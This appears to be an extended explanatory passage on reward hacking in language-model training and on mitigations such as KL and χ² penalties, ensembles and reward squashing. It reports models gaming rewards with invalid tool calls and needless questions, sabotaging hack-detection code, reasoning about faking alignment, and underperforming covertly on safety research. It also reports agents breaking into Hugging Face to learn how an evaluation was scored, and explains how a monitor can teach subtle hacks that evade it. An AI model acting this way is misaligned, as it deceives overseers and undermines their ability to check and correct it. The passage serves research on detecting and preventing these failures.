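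Composer also learned to exploit two faults in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has an 80% chance of failure, an attempt with valid calls averages −0.6, while a discarded one receives no penalty. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures and has changed the reward for edits.

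Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when people are using the agent for real work, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. That is plausible for code that fails to run. But Cursor found the excess questions through its own monitoring. Its engineers could correct the problem because they were tracking the share of responses with edits, which the reward did not keep from falling.

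### When the majority answer counts as correct

A model can also supply the reward entirely by itself. It answers each question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. Developers can use this method on questions that have no written solution.

Voting works because wrong answers often differ. A standard formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the majority of 11 independent answers a 75% chance of being right if each answer has a 60% chance. That chance falls to 25% if each answer has a 40% chance and all the wrong answers are the same. When the wrong answers are spread across several options, a correct answer can win with much less than half of the votes.

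Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three collections of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on other competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. When the model trained on two of the collections, this peak roughly matched the one from training with correct answers. When it trained on the third, harder collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the training reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

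This is a failure of the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum. The learning algorithm found one of the best policies for the reward as written.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how agreement grows when the majority answer is rewarded. As with competing strategies, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

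The calculation treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why models also start to solve problems on which their majority answer was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found such corrections in 13 of 66 hard test problems after 20 training steps. They attribute this to the fact that all problems share the same weights. In batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless the wrong votes on many problems push the weights in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times if they share a direction.

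Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving a model's answers wrong rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training would push the model away from correct answers.

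| Source of the errors | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. Majority voting behaved like random noise, which accounts for its early success.

Collapse would follow if the errors came to share a direction. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run that collapsed, in which the model drifted towards answering "1" to every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1. Linking this run to Wilson and colleagues' finding takes some inference, because they studied only the first 20 steps. Even in those steps, errors accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict,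 and training on correct answers ended ahead.

Collapse does not always damage everything the model knows. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that in its majority-vote runs, the reasoning text stayed largely intact, with a wrong final answer inserted at the end, and scores on other kinds of task barely changed. Shafayat and colleagues saw a more thorough breakdown, in which the model produced random text.

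Better settings delay the collapse but have not prevented it on large collections. He and colleagues tuned five rewards that models can compute for themselves, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using more votes makes training steadier. More votes don't help when the majority is wrong, however, and the paper describes a run in which nearly all the votes were wrong, agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

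Training is less likely to collapse on a small set of problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, with a small set, the model soon gives the same answer on every attempt at a given problem. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so learning stops before the model finds the shortcut of giving one answer to every problem. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its answers still vary, so learning continues.

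The other remedies bring in information from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by holding back 1% of the problems with known answers. They also stabilised training at a similar accuracy by using fixed majority answers from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed answers were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave far less of the useful update. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) substantially reduced collapse by obtaining true answers for some of the problems where the vote was wrong, although its best method needed to know the correct answers to choose those problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote.

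A model can sometimes judge its own work well if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own arithmetic. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit the checker, but its accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving.

### Chasing the reward model

Trainers who use a reward model can also update it as the agent changes. They collect judgements of the agent's newest answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements, and train the agent again. If the old reward model overrated padding, the agent will have produced many padded answers. The judges will mark these down, and the new reward model can learn from their ratings.

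Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest answers can create a new gap in its training data. If all of those answers are padded, comparing them with one another doesn't show that a shorter answer would be better. A reward model trained only on the latest answers may also lose what it learned from earlier comparisons, and the agent can return to an old loophole or find a new one. The agent and reward model could then keep changing in response to each other without either improving.

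Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human judges and compared answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. After the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, the true reward stayed positive at the same distance in the fourth round.

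Retraining on only the newest 1,000 comparisons clearly improved results, so fresh answers help even without a larger dataset. Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, but it takes more compute because the reward models process 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000. Averaging the old and new reward models did not work as a substitute for keeping the old comparisons at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, some ways of combining the models came close.

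Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. These figures come from one small model, so they don't establish a general limit. Human judges who like flattery would also teach every new reward model to reward it, however many rounds the trainers ran, and experiments that use a gold model can't reveal this problem.

The agent's starting point mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original model in each round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, the agent over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had lowered its entropy, so its outputs varied too little for it to benefit from the improved reward model.

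Some methods update the agent and the reward model together. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one called Cooper, in which the reward model learns from good answers selected by precise rule-based checks and bad answers written by a language model. The rules stay fixed as the agent changes, so the agent's habits can't alter which answers count as good.

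## Which habits does a flawed reward spread, and can the spread be predicted?

The goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers because a reward for playful writing tended to favour answers that mentioned them. In reinforcement learning, a habit becomes more common if the answers that show it score better than the rest during training, whether or not the designers meant to reward it. Similarly, in animal breeding, a trait becomes more common if the animals that carry it have more offspring.

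Population geneticists have equations for how fast a trait spreads, and AI developers have begun to adapt them. If the equations hold for language models, a developer could predict before a training run which bad habits a reward will encourage.

### A growth equation for habits

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation that the AI company used to forecast how the habits of its language model, Beam, would change during reinforcement learning. The forecast needs two measurements of the model, taken after supervised fine-tuning. The first, p, is the share of answers that show the habit. The second, g, is the habit's selective advantage, which is how many standard deviations answers with the habit score above the other answers in their group.

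GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so answers with the habit have an average advantage of g(1 − p) and the others have −gp. Each batch changes the weight of a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, by a learning constant κη times its share times its average advantage:

with the habit: κη × p × g(1 − p)

without it: κη × (1 − p) × (−gp)

The difference between these two is the rate at which the log-odds of the habit, L = log(p/(1 − p)), change per batch:

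dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × p(1 − p)

The habit grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and stays at its starting level if g is close to 0. Suppose κη is 0.05, g is 1, and 10% of answers show the habit. The first batch raises the log-odds by 0.009, which takes the share from 10% to about 10.08%. With the same constants, the time the habit takes to reach half of all answers depends heavily on its starting share.

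| Starting share | Batches until half of answers show the habit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 133 |
| 1% | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 |

A habit that is a tenth as common takes about ten times as long to spread, because few answers in each batch show it and training has little to reinforce. In the standard equation from population genetics, by contrast, the log-odds of a trait rise at the same rate however rare it is, so a rarer trait takes only moderately longer. Selection against a habit also slows as the habit becomes rarer. With g at −1, the share falls from 10% to 5% in 116 batches but takes 1,014 batches to fall from 1% to 0.5%. A penalty can therefore make a habit rare without removing it, and a later change in the reward could bring it back.

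The equation for the change in p has the right-hand side 2κηg × p²(1 − p)². Rad and colleagues' formula for checker errors has the same form. There the habit is giving a wrong answer, and its selective advantage g is −J/σ, so g is positive when the checker passes wrong answers more often than correct ones. The equation also fits Zhang's finding that weak tests did not make buggy programs more common, because a buggy program that passed had no selective advantage over a correct one.

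Designers sometimes have to teach a model a good habit before a reward can spread it. Reflection wanted its model Beam to decline factual questions that it couldn't answer, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Beam rarely declined at first, so the company fine-tuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the answers declined to guess. The reward then favored declining on some questions and answering on others. If the model is right 30% of the time on a question, answering earns an average of 0.3, so declining is better, but if it is right 80% of the time, answering earns 0.3 more than declining. During training, the rate of confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions that the model already knew stayed about the same.

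### How well the forecasts did

Reflection also derived an equation for the average reward, R:

dR/dt = κη × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward within a group. If σ is 0.4 and κη is 0.05, the average reward rises by 0.02 in the first batch. It stops rising once all the answers in each group score the same.

The company fitted κη to a single run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on how often at least one of several attempts already succeeded, correlated at 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the company's predictions account for 62% of the variation in the gains and the simpler forecast for 21%.

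This is good evidence that the spread of scores before training predicts much of what training will achieve. It does not directly test the habit equation, which can give different results from the reward equation. If a single habit decides whether an answer earns 1 or 0, the habit equation predicts that the average reward grows at a rate of 2κη × σ³. When 1% of answers succeed, that is about a fiftieth of the rate the reward equation predicts.

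The equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using the same κη and measurements taken only at the start. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against answers that followed a rigid template or used needless formatting. Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size, but the direction is often what a designer needs to choose between two rewards.

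The starting measurements came from only a few dozen groups of answers, which limits which habits the method can be used to predict. In 40 groups of 16 answers, a habit that occurs in 0.1% of answers overall has about a 53% chance of not appearing. Nobody can measure the advantage of a habit that hasn't appeared, and the most worrying behaviours may well start out this rare.

The equation also assumes that g stays roughly constant, but it did not in Wang and colleagues' run. With a constant g that fits the share of malformed answers at steps 100 and 2,000, the share would be above 99% by step 2,500. The actual share at that step was about 7%. Growth did speed up as the fault became more common, as the equation implies, but much less than it predicts.

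A model's starting score cannot replace these measurements. Reflection rewrote some of its fine-tuning examples to make the reasoning more concise and less templated. The model fine-tuned on the revised set started with the same score as the earlier version on the company's conversation tests, but its score rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe.

### Why a habit scores better

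A positive g shows that answers with a habit score better on average, but the habit may not be the cause. It may just occur more often in answers that are rewarded for something else, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Suppose a reward for playfulness gives playful answers 0.8 and plain ones 0.5, whether or not they mention goblins. If two-thirds of the answers with goblins are playful, they average 0.7. If one-third of the answers without goblins are playful, they average 0.6. The goblins then have a selective advantage of 0.1 in raw reward, even though removing the goblin from any single answer would leave its score unchanged.

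Penalizing the word "goblin" would not fix the underlying cause, because the same reward could still spread other verbal tics that go with playfulness, such as mentions of raccoons and pigeons. Hitchhiking may also explain why malformed answers spread in Wang and colleagues' run without earning any extra reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They aim to use measurement to settle disputes that have mostly rested on qualitative argument, and to let developers act on the pressure that produces a misaligned trait instead of on its symptoms. They tested the framework on several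 reinforcement learning pipelines.

### Spreading to tasks where the habit earns nothing

All of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights, so a habit that training rewards in one kind of task can appear in others. Reflection trained Beam to help simulated users who didn't give all the necessary information at the beginning, and some of these tasks required it to ask follow-up questions. Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The reward was right for the original tasks, and the fault appeared only outside them. Reflection reduced the fault by adding two graders to the reward for conversation, one that penalised unnecessary content and one that penalised withholding an answer.

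A more serious possibility than needless questions is that a model which learns to cheat on coding tests also becomes less honest in general. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success.

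The model's scores on tests of other misbehaviour got worse at about the same point in training that it learned to hack its reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. The training had not rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

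When the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that cheating against instructions makes a model more like the rule-breaking writers in its pretraining data, who also lie and sabotage. If the instructions allow hacking, it breaks no rule, so training should strengthen dishonesty less.

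The experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to hack. It provides little evidence about how often models learn to hack on their own, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to hack and chose environments where hacking would earn reward.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write that research suggests hacking could generalise to other misbehaviours, including deception and helping with harmful activities. They also cite Anthropic's August 2026 reward-seeker study for the dangers that a model might carry out cyberattacks on its own and might act to get around the language model that judges it.

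They also warn that a monitor that penalises hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The growth equation gives the same result. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1, a detected one earns 0, and honest attempts succeed half the time. If the monitor catches 90% of crude hacks and 10% of subtle ones, the average reward is 0.1 for crude hacks, 0.5 for honest attempts and 0.9 for subtle hacks. Training then makes crude hacks rarer and subtle ones more common, so hacking will appear to be going away in the monitor's reports.

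### Siding with the grader

The habit of working out what the grader rewards, and then doing it, could earn reward in nearly every task. A model is reward-seeking if it changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in training that was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

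Such reasoning is a poor measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo, therefore changed the belief and observed the behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treated some fact about the grader as true. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while another authority preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

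grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the other authority prefers them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a general preference for comprehensions would use them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be 0. In simpler tests, telling a model that graders prefer comprehensions might suggest to it that users do as well. Setting the grader against another authority also addresses this problem.

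The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more sensitive to graders, rather than to authorities in general.

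In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research also tested honesty, because coding style has no moral weight. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish the work only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
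|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test run only under the belief that graders reward honesty would have made the late checkpoint look more honest than the other.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose training they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two open-weight models to hack rewards. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points before this training and 86 points after. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit more weakly. The researchers also trained three more versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favoured the authority it had been trained to please.

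Agents have shown signs of similar behaviour outside these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Does the model have reward as its goal?

A large grader gap could mean that the model's goal is reward, but there are several other possible explanations. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, and their definition doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification.

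The model may also be following something that only correlated with reward in training. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. For a language model, the grader's preference has nearly always been the best available description of the task. A model that learned to look for the most exact statement of what counts as success would therefore follow the grader's preference in these tests, even if it was not pursuing reward. A student uses a marking scheme in the same way, to find out what an essay question is asking for.

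Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* objects more generally that training favours any motivation that leads to reinforced behaviour, and that reward-seeking is only one such motivation. The essay presents it as far from certain that any of these motivations will arise, and suggests that techniques such as inoculation prompting could help well-intentioned motivations do nearly as well in training. All of these motivations may produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward record can't be used to tell them apart. Their behaviour would differ in a new situation, such as one where the model believes that nobody will grade the result.

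Reward hacking alone is weak evidence of a goal. A model can learn to add a line that skips difficult tests every time without representing a grader. Højmark and colleagues also make this point, and expect reward-seeking mainly in models whose hacks are varied and sophisticated. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never hack if it believes that graders reward honest work.

Theory gives some reason to expect the general habit of reasoning about reward to dominate eventually. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which this reasoning competes with behaviours that score well without it. A trick for skipping tests earns reward only on coding tasks, whereas reasoning about the grader can earn it on every task. More varied training therefore makes the reasoning more likely to dominate, and enough variety can compensate for its being rarer at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the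 boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. If the slope were 1, reasoning that started out ten times as rare would need ten times as much variety to dominate. The trend across the o3 checkpoints is consistent with this model, but it comes from one run, in which training length increased and nobody varied task diversity separately.

### How often models hack now

Hacking doesn't always become common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that it was slow to emerge in models without prompting. The growth equation offers a reason, because a habit that starts in one answer in 1,000 can need thousands of batches to become common. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues avoided most of that delay by first training their model on descriptions of the hacks. Large developers can't rely on the delay, because they train for a long time and the web pages used in pretraining now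 contain many descriptions of reward hacking.

Hacking rates vary widely among finished models. In tests published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, they ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra is one of the strongest public models, so a capable model doesn't have to hack often. The comparison can't show why their rates differ, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training.

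A hacking rate of 0.8% is good evidence that a model seldom uses the hacks the test can detect on tasks like those in the test. It still amounts to about eight hacks per 1,000 tasks, a number of tasks that one agent might complete quickly. A small test can also miss hacking entirely, since a model that hacks on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a single hack.

Larger tests would fix the sampling error but not the problem Højmark and colleagues raise, which is that a reward-seeking model will score as well as an honest one if it recognises a test for hacking and believes the grader penalises hacking. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had read that graders reward honesty. A low hacking rate is more informative if it stays low when the model believes hacking will be rewarded, or that nobody is checking.

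A test for reward hacking can also miss other kinds of misbehaviour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the one with the lowest hacking rate, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. Doing less work would normally earn less reward, so this isn't an obvious case of hacking, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so nobody yet knows whether training favoured the habit directly or spread it along with something else it favoured.

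## How can an agent be kept from exploiting a flawed reward?

Designers often know that a reward is imperfect without knowing where it goes wrong. They can still limit how far the agent moves from a trusted policy, how far ahead it plans, or how much doubtful or very high scores count. Each limit also restricts some good behaviour, because a clever solution can earn the same reward as an exploit.

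### Staying near a trusted policy

The most common restraint is the KL penalty. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a weak answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

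| β | Weak | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 26.2% | 69.9% | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 77.6% | 11.7% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 46.9% | 52.2% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy overrates the exploit by 2, which multiplies the exploit's weight by e^(2/β). This factor is 7.4 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss from a flawed proxy always depends on an exponential factor of this kind. A strong penalty keeps the factor small, but with β at 1, the model still gives the weak answer a quarter of the time.

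Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed how to calculate the highest reward that any method can reach at a given divergence, using only the original model's answers. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, fell well short. Some of the performance lost under a KL penalty therefore comes from inefficient training rather than the penalty. Using best-of-n instead takes a lot of computation, since it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to approach the limit at high divergence. It can also exploit a reward model's errors as efficiently as it finds good answers.

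### Penalising where the agent ends up

A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions, and small changes in actions can add up. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step than a trusted policy would. Its action probabilities stay close to the trusted ones while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalises changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

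χ² = average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1

χ² divergence depends on the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the situations that the new policy visits. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it rises much more slowly. If the new policy spends half its time in a situation that the base policy visited 1% of the time, that situation adds about 2.0 nats to the KL divergence and 25 to χ². If the base policy visited it only 0.01% of the time, it adds about 4.3 nats to the KL divergence and 2,500 to χ². A χ² penalty can therefore catch rare, extreme answers that a KL penalty may miss when errors are heavy-tailed.

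The case for this penalty rests on the paper's definition of hacking as a fall in true reward below a base policy's. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits, as average speed does with short commutes while cars drive normally. Optimisation can break this correlation by taking the agent into other situations. If the original correlation is r, then

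gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1. The true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.375, and the true reward may have fallen.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. Higher numbers are better.

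| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

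Both penalties prevented the disasters in the "no penalty" column. The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task. For glucose, the gain came mainly from comparing visited situations instead of actions, since a KL penalty on visited situations did nearly as well, at −48.9. For the chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent because it writes one answer per prompt, and the small difference between χ² and KL is within the variation between runs. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which designers usually can't do.

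*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example where χ² is 1, this raises the guaranteed minimum increase in true reward from 0.375 to 0.46.

They also found that the earlier method undertrained the separate network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy does. Its agents therefore still reached situations that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits. The new method did better under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true one, but the designer still has to choose r. The best values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the tasks they tested.

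### Trusting uncertain scores less

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, usually by averaging. If five models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If half the variance in each model's error comes from a mistake they all share, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.77, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71.

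Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. These differences make ensembles useful, because an answer that exploits one model may get a low score from another.

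In a summarisation test, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model chose summaries that beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The better ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because it requires pretraining five models from scratch.

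Ensembles did not catch the errors that all their members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the model towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of its members' rewards, including any bias they share.

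Uncertainty can also reduce the reward directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures how much several value networks' estimates for an action differ and how much annotators disagree about its reward. The reward is discounted more as these differences grow. For example, if strong disagreement cut a reward of 10 to 5, the agent would prefer an undisputed reward of 6.

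Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking than with standard methods in small grid tasks, and almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the annotations. The annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty. The list-form answers are a counterexample, because every reward model gave them too high a score with low uncertainty. Discounting also makes the agent undervalue good but unfamiliar actions until the estimates agree.

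### Making very high scores count for less

A reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore squash the scores before training on them:

training reward = σ(score − reference score)

where σ, as in Verma's gate, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the reference score belongs to an answer from the original model. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new answer is better than the reference.

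Suppose the reference scores 2, a good answer scores 5 and an exploit scores 12. Squashing turns these scores into training rewards of 0.50, 0.95 and just under 1, which shrinks the exploit's lead over the good answer from 7 to 0.05. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the exploit's odds relative to the good answer by e⁷⁰ under the raw scores and by only 1.6 under the squashed ones. But Fu and colleagues used a much weaker penalty of 0.005, which gives a factor of about 13,000 even after squashing. A bounded reward therefore slows the move towards an exploit, but the exploit still earns the highest reward, so training also needs a penalty or an early stop.

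They compared this method with others in PPO runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another language model judged the trained models' responses against the original model's, and the win rates include a correction for length.

| Change to the reward | Win rate | Length of answers compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Squash the score (Fu and colleagues' method) | 70.8% | 1.3 times |
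| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Clip scores more than one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Train the reward model to separate quality from length | 0.0% | 4.1 times |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed, possibly because its limits follow the running average, so the upper limit rises with the model's scores. The methods in the last two rows change the reward model itself. Such repairs can fail badly, as when the method designed to remove a bias towards length produced the longest answers of all.

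Squashing the scores barely improved peak performance during training. It mainly made good performance last longer, which gives trainers more time to stop before the model gets worse. It made less difference for a Qwen model that was already stable with raw scores.

### Forbidding a known exploit

Designers often subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the reward, but a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. If hiding a patch of dirt raises the proxy by 3 and carries a penalty of 2, the agent still gains 1 by hiding it. A constraint instead sets a limit, such as one hidden patch per episode, that applies however much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it.

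Osei wrote a cost for the simulated robot that hid dirt under a rug. It adds 1 for every patch the robot covers and 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, so

patches gone from view = patches delivered + cost

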